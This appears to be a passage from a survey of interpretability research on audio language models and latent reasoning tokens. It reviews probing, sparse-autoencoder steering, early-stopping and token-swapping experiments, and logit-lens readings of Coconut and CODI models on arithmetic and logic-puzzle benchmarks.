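A method that labels hidden states with the words a person spoke can't show that the person sounded angry. The hidden states of the interleaved models may contain little information about tone, because units based on HuBERT capture it poorly. Continuous features preserve more of it. At layer 31 of Ultravox, Billa's linear probes still explained 83 per cent of the variation in loudness and 31 per cent of the variation in pitch. The figures for Qwen2-Audio were 86 and 48 per cent.

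The models seem to make little use of this information. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken by actors with different emotions. The five models that accept audio identified the emotion 17 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with 16.9 per cent for always choosing the most common emotion. Adding the transcript lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 34.0 to 19.8 per cent, apparently because the neutral words outweighed the voice. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, all five scored below the 32.6 per cent they would have got by always choosing the most common label. Newer models may do better.

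Results are more encouraging on a wider range of tasks. Hsu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni on a benchmark in which stress, intonation, pauses or background sounds can determine the answer. The model scored 34 points higher with the audio than with text alone, although part of the gap comes from differences in how it formatted its answers.

*AudioLens* (2025) uses the logit lens to trace attributes of a sound inside models, and scores each layer by how much information it contributes about them. This method works for attributes that have a name in the vocabulary, but is less suited to others, such as a gradual change in speaking rate.

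Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, interpreted hidden states without using the vocabulary. They studied CosyVoice3, which turns text into speech using a language model with half a billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's hidden states into 16,384 features, about 50 of them active at a time. For each feature that responded mainly to speech positions, they cut one-second clips around its strongest responses and had Gemini 3.0 Pro describe what the clips had in common. The descriptions included laughter, breaths, accents, individual speech sounds and the speaker's gender.

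Many of these descriptions are unreliable. Gemini also had to use each description to tell new examples of a feature from examples of other features. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the descriptions scored 0.92 for text features, 0.65 for audio features and 0.56 for features that responded to both. The same model wrote and checked the descriptions, which could make the scores too high.

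Changing individual features gave clearer results and showed that some influence how the model speaks. Strengthening one feature raised the probability of laughter, as judged by a separate classifier, from 0.015 to 0.79. Shifting another moved the estimated probability of a male voice from 0.63 to 0.94 or 0.06. A third changed the length of the spoken part from 4.0 seconds to 10.6 or 2.8 seconds without changing the words. Koriagin and colleagues selected candidate features partly by changing them and measuring the resulting sound, so these three successes are weak evidence of how often descriptions of audio features are right. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses the same approach to find and adjust features for emotion. Both studies concern models that produce speech, and a feature that makes one model laugh may not help another recognise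 laughter.

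## Does the model need its latent reasoning tokens, and do they hold several paths at once?

Latent reasoning tokens have no transcript, but researchers can check whether the model gives the same answer without them. If it does, there is little reason to treat their content as part of the reasoning. A token might contain nothing about the problem, or only a copy of an answer the model had already worked out while processing the question. In either case, decoding the token wouldn't show how the model reached its answer.

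Most of the evidence comes from three tasks. GSM8k-Aug is a large collection of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, including the puzzle about Carmen's crosswords and sudokus. The other two, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, consist of logic puzzles with invented words. A ProsQA question lists a few dozen statements, then asks which of two categories someone belongs to. In one example, Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus, so the answer is zhorpus.

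The statements form a graph in which each category is a node and each statement links one node to another. Hao and colleagues gave ProsQA many links that lead away from the answer so that a model would have to search. In PrOntoQA, the model has to decide whether a statement is true or false, and there are fewer misleading links.

### Stopping the reasoning early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on each task, with six latent tokens. They inserted the marker that ends latent reasoning after zero to five tokens, which forced the model to answer early. If a(ℓ) is the answer after ℓ latent tokens, their two measures are

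$$\text{first match} = \min\{\ell : a(\ell) = a(6)\}, \qquad \text{stable match} = \min\{\ell : a(m) = a(6) \text{ for all } m \ge \ell\}$$

Suppose a model answers Carmen's puzzle with 90, 40, 70, 90, 70, 70 and 70 as the number of latent tokens rises from zero to six. The first match with its final answer, 70, comes at two tokens. The stable match comes at four, because the answer stays at 70 from then on. Both measures compare the model's answers with its own final answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

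The table gives the average first match and stable match as percentages of the full reasoning. For models that reason in writing, the researchers removed whole steps instead of latent tokens.

| Base model | Task | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GSM8k-Aug | 98.1 / 99.3 | 54.4 / 69.0 | 44.2 / 53.6 |
| | PrOntoQA | 45.5 / 47.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.5 |
| | ProsQA | 92.0 / 97.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.5 / 4.0 |
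| Llama | GSM8k-Aug | 89.3 / 90.6 | 19.5 / 22.5 | 30.9 / 37.7 |
| | PrOntoQA | 54.6 / 54.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.7 |
| | ProsQA | 71.1 / 74.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.7 |

On the logic puzzles, the latent reasoning models almost always gave the same answer with no latent tokens as with all of them. Guessing would have matched only about half the time, since each puzzle has two possible answers. On arithmetic, the models needed some of their tokens, from about four of the six for Coconut on GPT-2 to between one and two for Coconut on Llama.

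A model that can manage without its latent tokens might still use them when it has them. To test this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each of the six tokens with the average token for its position, calculated over many problems, so that the tokens contained nothing specific to the current problem. Accuracy on the logic puzzles changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. On arithmetic with GPT-2, it fell by 26.0 points for Coconut and 31.5 for CODI. With Llama, it fell by 5.8 points for Coconut and 25.0 for CODI.

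The drops on arithmetic may overstate what the tokens contribute. Coconut on GPT-2 normally scores 33.1 per cent, so a loss of 26 points leaves it at about 7, well below the 16.8 per cent of a GPT-2 trained to answer immediately. The average tokens apparently pushed the model towards wrong answers as well as removing information. The contrast with the logic puzzles is still very large and agrees with the early-stopping results, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to decode only the arithmetic tokens.

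### Does the gain come from training?

Latent reasoning models do very well on ProsQA, which is surprising if their latent tokens do nothing on that task. Using GPT-2, Coconut scored 98.0 per cent, compared with 76.0 for a model trained to answer immediately and 74.2 for one that writes out its reasoning.

One difference is that the model trained to answer at once never sees a worked solution, while Coconut and CODI both learn from them. Coconut also went through the training data 50 times on GPT-2, compared with 25 for the other two models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed these differences with a method from a blog post by Cywiński and colleagues. They trained a single model to answer in three ways, adding up the losses for each:

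$$L = L_{\text{latent}} + L_{\text{written}} + L_{\text{direct}}$$

CODI's loss also includes the usual term that compares hidden states. Markers after the question determine whether the model answers at once, writes out its reasoning or uses latent tokens. All three modes share weights and training data, so any difference in accuracy must come from what happens between the question and the answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

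| Model | ProsQA, at once | ProsQA, written | ProsQA, latent | GSM8k-Aug, at once | GSM8k-Aug, written | GSM8k-Aug, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 94.2 | 88.2 | 94.2 | 22.4 | 41.3 | 22.1 |
| Coconut, Llama | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 29.2 | 59.4 | 30.1 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 80.0 | 27.8 | 37.2 | 33.7 |
| CODI, Llama | 96.8 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 36.1 | 53.6 | 33.7 |

Coconut's 22-point lead on ProsQA over answering immediately disappears. With CODI, the two modes score within 0.4 points of each other on both logic tasks. Most of the advantage in the separately trained models must therefore have come from training on worked solutions.

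The Coconut paper already contained evidence for this. Hao and colleagues trained one version of GPT-2 through the same stages but deleted the reasoning steps without replacing them. In another version, they replaced the steps with a fixed "pause" token, which gives the model extra positions to compute on but passes no hidden state back to the input.

| Version of GPT-2 | GSM8k (%) | PrOntoQA (%) | ProsQA (%) |
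|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, pause tokens | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, nothing in between | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Trained to answer at once | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |

They noted that computing capacity may not be what limits a model on the two logic tasks.

The two controls give different results on arithmetic. In the Coconut paper, latent tokens score 10 points higher than pause tokens on GSM8k. In the three-mode GPT-2 model, they give no advantage. But that model's latent mode scored only 22.1 per cent, compared with 33.1 for a model trained on latent reasoning alone, so learning three modes at once may have prevented it from learning to use its latent tokens. If so, the three-mode result on arithmetic reflects joint training more than it reflects Coconut.

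It is unclear whether latent tokens raise or lower accuracy for CODI with Llama. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that they lowered accuracy on arithmetic by 2.4 points, while Cywiński and colleagues had measured a gain of 4.9 points with the same kind of model. Comparing the CODI paper's separately trained models suggests a much larger gain of 24.7 points.

A model may be able to answer PrOntoQA questions without reasoning through them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that a model can answer every question by starting at the person's name and always moving to the category with the most onward links. In one puzzle, Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus. Vumpus has two onward links and lorpus has one, and the correct path goes through vumpus. A category with more links appears more often in the question, so a model could choose the path by counting words. The researchers didn't show that models use this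 trick, but because it works, high accuracy on PrOntoQA is weak evidence of reasoning.

### Swapping tokens in larger models

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang and colleagues tested Coconut on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3. They trained each one on PrOntoQA and gave it five latent tokens.

Their clearest result comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They replaced the model's latent tokens with those it had produced for a different question and checked whether its answer changed. This is a harsher test than using average tokens, because the swapped tokens contain misleading information as well as lacking the right information. Accuracy changed by less than 3.5 points in all four models, and 8 to 23 per cent of answers changed. When they swapped written reasoning in the same way, accuracy fell by 19 to 50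 points and more than half the answers changed.

They also edited the tokens' vectors to push the models towards a different kind of answer. In one test, they tried to make the models answer questions about their opinions in a happy tone, with GPT-4o as the judge. Editing the latent tokens produced the intended tone in 4 to 18 per cent of answers, about the same as with no edit, compared with 47 to 100 per cent when the researchers edited the written reasoning. Results were broadly similar for harmful requests, although in two of the models editing the written reasoning also had little effect.

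Zhang and colleagues concluded that the tokens are mostly placeholders, partly from these results. The conclusion is reasonable for these models and tasks, but the design limits how far it extends. The models learned latent reasoning on PrOntoQA, which smaller models can solve without latent tokens, so training did little to make them use the tokens. The researchers then tested the models on general knowledge and personality. They didn't alter latent tokens on arithmetic, where the other studies found that the tokens matter.

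The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven. A written explanation usually ends by stating an answer, so a model given another question's explanation can copy the wrong answer. Written explanations also normally take up far more than five positions, so there are more places where an edit can have an effect.

The same paper tests whether Coconut encourages models to rely on superficial cues. The researchers trained Llama 3 on a version of MMLU in which about 75 per cent of the correct answers were option C. On a balanced test, about 70 per cent of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30 per cent after training on the original data.

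They also used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Before each question, they placed a passage that gave plenty of information about the correct answer without stating it outright. A model trained with these passages scored nearly 100 per cent when the test included them, 13 per cent when it didn't, and almost zero when the passage was about a wrong answer. A model trained without them scored slightly above 60 per cent in all three conditions.

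These results show that a Coconut model can learn a shortcut, but not that latent tokens cause it to. Almost any model would learn to favour C if three quarters of the training answers were C. Testing whether latent tokens matter would require a model trained on the same biased data with written reasoning throughout, and the paper reports no such comparison. The researchers note that mistakes caused by the passage rose from 20 per cent after the first pass through the HotpotQA data, which used only written reasoning, to nearly 100 per cent after the second, when latent tokens were in use. But by then the model had also seen the biased data twice. The paper calls its own explanation of why Coconut relies on shortcuts largely speculative.

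### The case for parallel search

The most ambitious claim about latent reasoning tokens is that one token can hold several lines of reasoning at once. A model commits to one path when it writes "Tom is a bompus", but a single vector could in principle represent every category Tom belongs to. The model could then follow the links from all these categories at once and drop the dead ends later. Computer scientists call this *breadth-first search*, and researchers who study latent reasoning call the mixed state a *superposition*.

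Hao and colleagues based the claim on a test in which they switched Coconut back to text after one or two latent tokens and measured the probability of each category it might name next. In their example, Alex is a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus and a grimpus. After one latent token, lempus had the highest probability, 0.33. After two, rorpus, which follows from grimpus, had a probability of 0.87. If the model had already chosen lempus, it could not have moved on to rorpus, so the researchers concluded that the first token had held several options at once.

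Across the test set, the model spread probability over more candidates after the first latent token than after the second. Its probabilities also separated right from wrong categories more clearly near the ends of the graph, where few links remain to follow. Hao and colleagues argue that this makes it useful to delay a choice until the search is close to the possible answers.

They also varied how many reasoning steps the model took as latent tokens before writing out the rest. With more latent tokens, accuracy rose and the model invented fewer links. Search could explain this, but so could having fewer steps to write, since writing may itself cause errors on this task. The three-mode version of GPT-2 trained with Coconut scored 88.2 per cent on ProsQA when it wrote out its reasoning and 94.2 per cent when it answered at once.

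A similar objection applies to the probabilities. A language model always assigns probabilities to many possible next words, so a spread over four categories shows that the model was unsure which to write, but not that it was working out the consequences of all four.

**What the architecture can do.** Theoretical work shows that parallel search with latent tokens is possible. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe a construction by Zhu and colleagues from 2025, in which the i-th latent token is the average embedding of all the nodes that can be reached in i steps:

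$$h_i = \frac{1}{|V_i|} \sum_{v \in V_i} e_v$$

$V_i$ is the set of those nodes and $e_v$ is the embedding of node v. Suppose, as an idealised case, that the embeddings all have length 1 and are orthogonal. If four nodes can be reached, $h_i$ has an inner product of 1/4 with each of them and 0 with every other node. The model can therefore tell which of the two categories in the question is reachable without choosing a path. Zhu and colleagues also trained a small two-layer model from scratch on a modified version of ProsQA, and its latent tokens had higher inner products with reachable nodes than with unreachable ones.

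A construction of this kind proves that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out the search, but not that ordinary training finds such weights. For a pretrained model like GPT-2, most of the evidence suggests that it doesn't.

### What the fine-tuned models do

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, trained Coconut on GPT-2 and ProsQA in the usual way. The model scored 99.0 per cent with six latent tokens and 96.6 per cent when it had to answer straight after the question. The difference is slightly larger than Dilgren and Wiegreffe found, but would still be only 12 questions on the standard test set of 500. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that when the model's initial prediction is uncertain, the latent tokens may act as an echo chamber and strengthen the answer to which it already gives the highest probability.

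They then applied the logit lens to each latent token and sorted the categories in the puzzle into four groups. In Tom's puzzle, suppose that every bompus is also an impus, and that nothing useful follows from being an impus. For someone who has got as far as bompus, the groups are:

- the correct next category (wumpus)
- wrong neighbours, which are one link away but lead nowhere useful (impus)
- the final answer (zhorpus)
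- all other categories

A model that reasons step by step should favour wumpus first and zhorpus only at the end, as the model with written reasoning did. A model that searches in parallel should at first split its probability between wumpus and impus. The Coconut model instead favoured the final answer from the start. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that it finds the answer in a single pass over the question and then copies it from one latent token to the next.

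Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the same view and used it to reinterpret the earlier results. According to them, the most probable category after the first latent token is usually the model's final answer, which the Coconut paper doesn't mention. That claim doesn't obviously fit the published example, where the leading category after two tokens was only two steps from Alex, while answers in ProsQA are at least three steps away. The two teams may have measured different things, because Hao and colleagues asked the model to continue a written chain of steps, and a model can name a sensible next step even if it already has the answer.

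### Soft Thinking

Pretrained models can also receive a mixture of words directly, with no extra training. In a method called Soft Thinking, the model calculates the usual probabilities for its next word, but instead of choosing one word, it feeds back the average of the word embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

$$\tilde{e}_t = \sum_k p_{t,k} \, e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is the embedding of vocabulary item k and $p_{t,k}$ is its probability at step t. In practice, the sum includes only the most probable items. The Soft Thinking paper suggests that the mixture preserves several lines of reasoning. Because the items in the mixture are known, the method offers a cleaner test of whether a model can process two continuations at once.

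Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Single-Threaded Reasoners*, ran this test on reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. In one example, the input after the word "Okay" was a mixture of 56 per cent "so" and 44 per cent "let". The model then gave a probability of 90 per cent to "I", which follows "so", and less than one in a million to "me", which follows "let". If it were following both words, it should have given "me" a substantial probability.

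They repeated the comparison over nearly a million steps of QwQ-32B working on competition mathematics. At each soft step, they ran the model on the mixture, on the mixture's most probable word alone, and on its second most probable word alone. The predictions from the mixture were usually almost identical to those from the most probable word, and often had almost nothing in common with those from the second.

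Rizvi-Martel and colleagues made a similar comparison on the same model and also measured the hidden states. Replacing the mixture with its top word hardly changed these states, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. In the middle layers, the logit lens gave practically the same predictions for both inputs. The researchers describe this as a collapse to one interpretation within the first few layers.

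However, there was often little to collapse because, as Rizvi-Martel and colleagues acknowledge, the inputs were already close to a single word. The average entropy of the mixing weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, was only 0.18 nats, about the same as for a mixture of roughly 96 per cent one word and 4 per cent another. Many of the real mixtures also combined punctuation marks or words of similar function. A blend of two kinds of bracket, for example, doesn't represent two ways of solving a problem.

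Wu and colleagues dealt with this by building more balanced mixtures. They picked steps where the two top words led to clearly different continuations, set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and used the logit lens to see how many of each word's predictions appeared at each layer. Predictions from both words became more common during the first two or three layers. After that, the first word's predictions dominated while the second word's faded. The model therefore starts to process both words but drops the weaker one long before the output.

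Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also gave a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, equal mixtures of randomly chosen words. Its predictions became sharply concentrated only in the last layers, and those of a copy with random weights never did. They attribute the difference to pretraining, which rewards a model for settling on one next word. The copy is a weak control, since a network with random weights gives spread-out predictions whatever its input.

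If the top word dominates, Soft Thinking should behave much like a model that always chooses its most probable word. Wu and colleagues found that its reasoning overlapped more with the text from such a model than ordinary sampled reasoning did. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Words sampled at random | Most probable word | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with noise |
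|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 76.9 | 79.2 | 84.6 |

The last column shows a variant in which the researchers add random noise to the words' scores before mixing them:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((g_i + \log \pi_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((g_k + \log \pi_k)/\tau\big)}$$

$\pi_i$ is the word's original probability, $g_i$ is the noise and τ controls how evenly the new weights $y_i$ are spread. Adding the noise raised the averages to between 1.1 and 1.6 points above ordinary sampling. Noise sometimes gives a less likely word the largest weight, so the model can try a different path on each attempt while still following one at a time. The improvement therefore doesn't require parallel search. Wu and colleagues credit it to this randomness and the extra information in a mixture.

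These results come from pretrained models that were never trained on mixed inputs. A model trained to use such inputs could behave differently.

### Models trained from scratch

The best evidence for parallel search in a trained model comes from small networks trained from scratch. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with different numbers of layers on a simplified version of ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 symbols.

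| Layers | Accuracy without latent tokens (%) | Accuracy with latent tokens (%) | Gain from latent tokens (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.8 | 94.5 | 80.7 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 96.2 | 80.2 |
| 8 | 62.8 | 80.7 | 17.9 |
| 12 | 63.0 | 61.6 | −1.4 |

The two-layer model clearly needs its latent tokens. The logit lens showed the pattern expected of parallel search, with most of the probability on the correct next category and a substantial share on its wrong neighbours. The pattern remained even with earlier training on written reasoning, so learning to predict written steps doesn't by itself prevent it.

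In the 8- and 12-layer models, the pattern disappeared and the final answer showed up early. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues take this to mean that models with spare capacity tend to use shortcuts. But these deeper models were also much less accurate with latent tokens, so they may have trained badly.

The training method differs from ordinary Coconut in a way that probably matters. At each step i, the model has to use i latent tokens to name the i-th node on the path. This gives every latent token its own target, which neither Coconut nor CODI does. That target is the "correct next" category that the researchers later look for. A model that isn't yet sure of the path will spread its probability over the neighbours. The small models also differ from the fine-tuned GPT-2 in depth, vocabulary and pretraining, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference is decisive.

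### Search while processing the question

Models that don't need their latent tokens may still search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that the search could happen while the model processes the question, before the first latent token. They also say a model might search during latent reasoning if it isn't cut short. However, replacing the latent tokens with averages made no difference on the logic puzzles.

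The results by depth fit the first possibility. Each layer can combine information from different positions, so a model with 12 layers can follow several links in one pass over the question. A two-layer model can follow very few, so it has to feed its hidden state back and run again. If this is right, a model would need latent tokens only for problems that take more consecutive steps than its layers can provide. This would also explain why GPT-2 doesn't need them for ProsQA but does for arithmetic, where each calculation may depend on the result of the one before.

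Neither team looked for a search in the hidden states of the question. If the fine-tuned models do search there, a lens applied only to the latent tokens would miss the search and show an answer the model had already reached.

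## What can be read from latent reasoning tokens?

Coconut and CODI need at least some of their latent tokens for school arithmetic. On these problems, the logit lens often shows the intermediate results of an ordinary written solution in the latent tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe give the example of Carmen's puzzle, whose written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70.

The table shows the lens output for a Coconut version of GPT-2 that answered correctly. There are seven vectors for six latent tokens because the model produces the first vector at the marker that opens latent reasoning. It feeds the first six vectors back as latent tokens. The seventh, the hidden state at the last latent position, is not fed back because the next input is the closing marker.

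| Vector | Top-ranked item | Operands ranked second or third |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer marker | 3 and 10 |
| 2 | 30 | – |
| 3 | End-of-text marker | – |
| 4 | Answer marker | 5 and 8 |
| 5 | 40 | – |
| 6 | Answer marker | 30 |
| 7 | 70 | – |

The numbers 3 and 10 appear just before 30, 5 and 8 appear just before 40, and 30 appears again just before 70. A reader who knew nothing about the model could nearly write out the solution from this table.

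One example of reading a latent token proves little, because researchers can choose the problem that gives the clearest reading. Hao and colleagues published a reading of one latent token in one problem, and Shen and colleagues published a few cases from CODI. Later studies intervened on the latent vectors or counted how often a full solution appears in them.

### Two stored results in CODI

In a December 2025 blog post, Cywiński and colleagues tested a CODI version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 1,000 problems, which they made by filling 20 templates with numbers from 1 to 10. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members, recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits another 2. The intermediate results are 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 × 2 = 16, and the answer is 8 + 16 = 24.

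The logit lens showed 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth. Across the problem set, these two positions gave a high probability to the two intermediate results. Most of the other vectors produced low-probability tokens with no clear meaning. The final answer did not appear in any of them, which is consistent with CODI's training examples leaving out the last step.

The intermediate results were highly probable even when the model's answer was wrong. The model can evidently represent 8 and 16 and still combine them incorrectly, so finding the correct intermediate results in the latent vectors doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

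To find out whether the stored numbers mattered, the team overwrote individual vectors with averages from other problems, which blurs whatever those problems don't have in common. Accuracy stayed the same when the other problems had the same intermediate results. When they had different results, accuracy fell noticeably, but only if the overwritten vector was the third or fifth. Making the last two vectors random didn't reduce accuracy.

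Cywiński and colleagues then replaced only the second intermediate result. For example, if the fifth vector comes from problems in which that result is 12, the answer to the team problem should change from 24 to 8 + 12 = 20. The model gave the expected new answer much more often than after a random replacement, but probably still in a minority of cases, since they describe the frequency as "not very high". They point out that the question itself still pointed to the old answer.

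In a final test, they removed the specific numbers from the question by averaging its hidden states over 50 versions of each template. The model then almost never answered correctly. Putting the original latent vectors back raised accuracy to about 20 per cent, compared with 55 per cent normally. Averaged vectors from other problems worked equally well if they had the right intermediate results, but didn't help if they had the wrong ones. The latent vectors therefore seem to contribute mainly the intermediate results.

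The experiments are better evidence than a lens reading alone because the researchers predicted how the answer would change and were often right. But every template needed exactly two intermediate results, which made it easy to find the fixed positions where the model stored them. In a mixed set of problems, those positions are not fixed.

### Storing and computing

Only some of CODI's vectors give a meaningful number. *Scratchpad Thinking*, a 2025 workshop paper written at about the same time as the Cywiński post, proposes that this is because the model stores numbers at even-numbered steps and calculates with them at odd-numbered steps. Its experiments include attention analysis, patching and probes based on a sparse autoencoder. Disturbing numerical features did the most damage at the storage steps, and when the researchers forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after the calculation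 steps.

neverix, in *neverix's Shortform*, reproduced a similar pattern but found the results at odd-numbered tokens, with seemingly random characters at the even-numbered ones. This looks like a contradiction, but it may only be a difference in counting. Cywiński and colleagues number the vectors from one and find the results at the third and fifth. Dilgren and Wiegreffe number them from zero, so in their own CODI version of Llama the results appear at 2 and 4. If *Scratchpad Thinking* also starts from zero, its storage steps are the ones where everyone else sees a number.

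A series of blog posts tried the tuned lens on the model that Cywiński and colleagues released. In the first post, a tuned lens trained on ordinary text read the latent vectors better than one trained on the latent vectors themselves. The blogger suggested this was because CODI's latent vectors stay close to the vectors of text. A simpler explanation is that the model's own prediction at many latent positions is a meaningless token, so a lens trained there learns to return meaningless tokens. The same problem probably explains why the tuned lens fails on image tokens.

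The first post also reports that the tuned lens, unlike the logit lens, reveals the final answer during latent reasoning, but its main example doesn't show that the lens can find the correct answer early. In that example, the problem about the growing team, the lens shows 10, which is the sum of the three numbers in the question. The correct answer is 24. The 10 may be an incorrect candidate answer or a number with no role in the model's calculation.

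*Latent Reasoning Sprint #2* checked some of these results more systematically. Every version of the lens found the final answer most often at steps 2 and 4, whether the blogger counted only the top candidate or the top ten. The tuned lens trained on latent vectors didn't work on other hidden states. A linear probe trained to distinguish intermediate results from final answers responded most strongly at steps 3 and 5. The odd-numbered steps aren't all alike, though, because the word "Therefore" appeared in the lens readings only after step 3 and became more common up to step 6. In *Latent Reasoning Sprint #4*, the first two principal components of the hidden states clearly separated odd from even steps.

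So CODI's vectors differ from one step to the next, but describing them as alternating between storing and computing may be too simple. Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw a similar alternation in CODI on GPT-2. In CODI on Llama, results appeared at some tokens and not others, with no clear alternation. They did not see the pattern in Coconut, which fits Carmen's puzzle, where the results appear at the second, fifth and seventh vectors. Aswal and colleagues did find step-wise alternation in Coconut, and also in a GPT-2 model that had only learned to write out its reasoning, so the alternation isn't specific to CODI's training method. Its strength and timing varied between models.

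### Searching for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined how often the vectors contain a whole solution, as they do for Carmen's puzzle. They took 1,194 test problems from GSM8k-Aug, each with a gold reasoning trace, and listed the ten highest-ranked vocabulary items at every latent position. For three of their four models, ten items cover at least 90 per cent of the probability in a typical problem. The fourth, CODI on Llama, spreads its probability more widely and would need 5,000 items for the same coverage, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe still used ten.

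Their *backtracking search* starts from the answer and works backwards. In Carmen's puzzle, it goes as follows:

1. Check that 70 is among the top ten items where the model gives its answer.
2. Look for 30 and 40, the operands of the last equation, at earlier positions.
3. Look for 5 and 8 at a position before 40, and for 10 and 3 at a position before 30.
4. Count the trace as found only if every number has a place.

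More formally, the search looks for an assignment π of numbers to positions such that

$$v \in \text{Top10}\big(h_{\pi(v)}\big) \ \text{for every number } v, \qquad \pi(a) < \pi(r) \ \text{whenever } a \text{ is an operand of } r$$

Here $h_{\pi(v)}$ is the hidden state at the position assigned to v. The search ignores operators such as "+" or "×" because the models rarely represent them in a readable form.

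The search found the gold trace in 54 per cent of the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly. Many problems have more than one valid solution, and a second data set supplied alternatives, for a median of five traces per problem. The figure rose to 65 per cent when a match with any of these traces counted. It rose to 93 per cent when the search could also take operands, such as 10, 3, 5 and 8, directly from the question instead of having to find them in the latent vectors.

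The other three models depend much more on this last allowance. When the search could use numbers from the question, it found a trace in 65 to 71 per cent of their correct answers, compared with only 8 to 17 per cent when it could not. In these models, the lens mostly shows results and not operands. For example, one question asks how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days if he eats 2 a day and 4 yogurts cost $5. The latent vectors of CODI on GPT-2 showed 60 (the number of yogurts) and 15 (the number of four-packs), and the model then correctly answered 75. The lens did not show how it had arrived at 60. This makes sense because a model can take the 2 and the 30 from the question through attention and does not need to copy them.

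The allowance also makes the test much easier. Carmen's solution contains seven different numbers, but with the allowance the search has to find only 30 and 40 in the latent vectors. A two-step solution has one intermediate result, and a one-step solution has none, so for a one-step solution a correct answer alone would be enough to pass. The 93 per cent is therefore best read as the share of problems in which the lens shows the intermediate results rather than the full reasoning.

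As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five traces from other problems with the same number of steps. The best of the five turned up in only 2 to 8 per cent of cases, so ten items per position are too few to match just any solution. But the control is fairly easy to pass, because a trace from another problem usually involves different numbers and a different answer. It can't rule out the most plausible false solutions, which combine the question's own numbers in the wrong way.

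The search also found a gold trace in 24 to 36 per cent of *wrong* answers. In one problem, Bailey gets $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the model has to work out how much she started with. The correct steps are 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. A Coconut model's latent vectors showed 40, but the model then added it to 100 and answered 140. The correct answer, 60, still ranked sixth at the position where the model gave its answer, so the search counted the gold trace as found. The vectors contained the wrong solution more strongly, but the search didn't report this because it only looked for the correct one.

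Dilgren and Wiegreffe take the search's higher success rate among correct answers as a sign that the models follow the expected solution. Part of the difference comes from the measure itself, because the search requires the correct answer to be among the top ten at the end, which is automatic when the model is right. When the model was wrong, the correct answer was in the top ten in only 46.5 to 56 per cent of cases, so the search could not have succeeded in more than about half of them.

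### Traces that the search misses

The search can also fail when the vectors are readable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined correct answers for which the search found nothing and described three causes.

A valid solution can be missing from the list. In a problem about crabs, the gold trace adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46 to get 122. The Coconut model showed 36 and 46 but skipped 76, apparently adding all three numbers at once. The alternative solutions all had the same number of steps as the gold trace, so none matched.

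A second cause is the way the lens represents numbers. It can't show a number that the tokeniser splits into pieces, so the researchers count such a number as present if its first non-zero piece appears. "5" can therefore stand for 0.5. In a problem about a watermelon harvest, the gold trace writes 30 per cent as 30/100, but the model showed only 30, so the search for 100 failed.

Finally, a trace can be almost complete. In a problem about recycling, every intermediate result except 21 appeared in the vectors. The lens showed 210 and 2100 at one position. These may have been distorted readings of 21, or the model may have merged two steps into one.

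For these reasons, Dilgren and Wiegreffe regard their percentages as a lower limit on how interpretable the models are. But the search can also overcount, by finding a number that is present by chance or plays no part in the answer, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which all the intermediate results of the reference solution must appear in the right order. CODI passed on 39 per cent of questions and Coconut on 19 per cent. Random numbers of the same length passed on at most 0.3 per cent, and a control without any reasoning passed on 3.8 per cent. CODI did better than Coconut here but worse on GPT-2 in the backtracking search, so neither study shows that one method is generally more readable.

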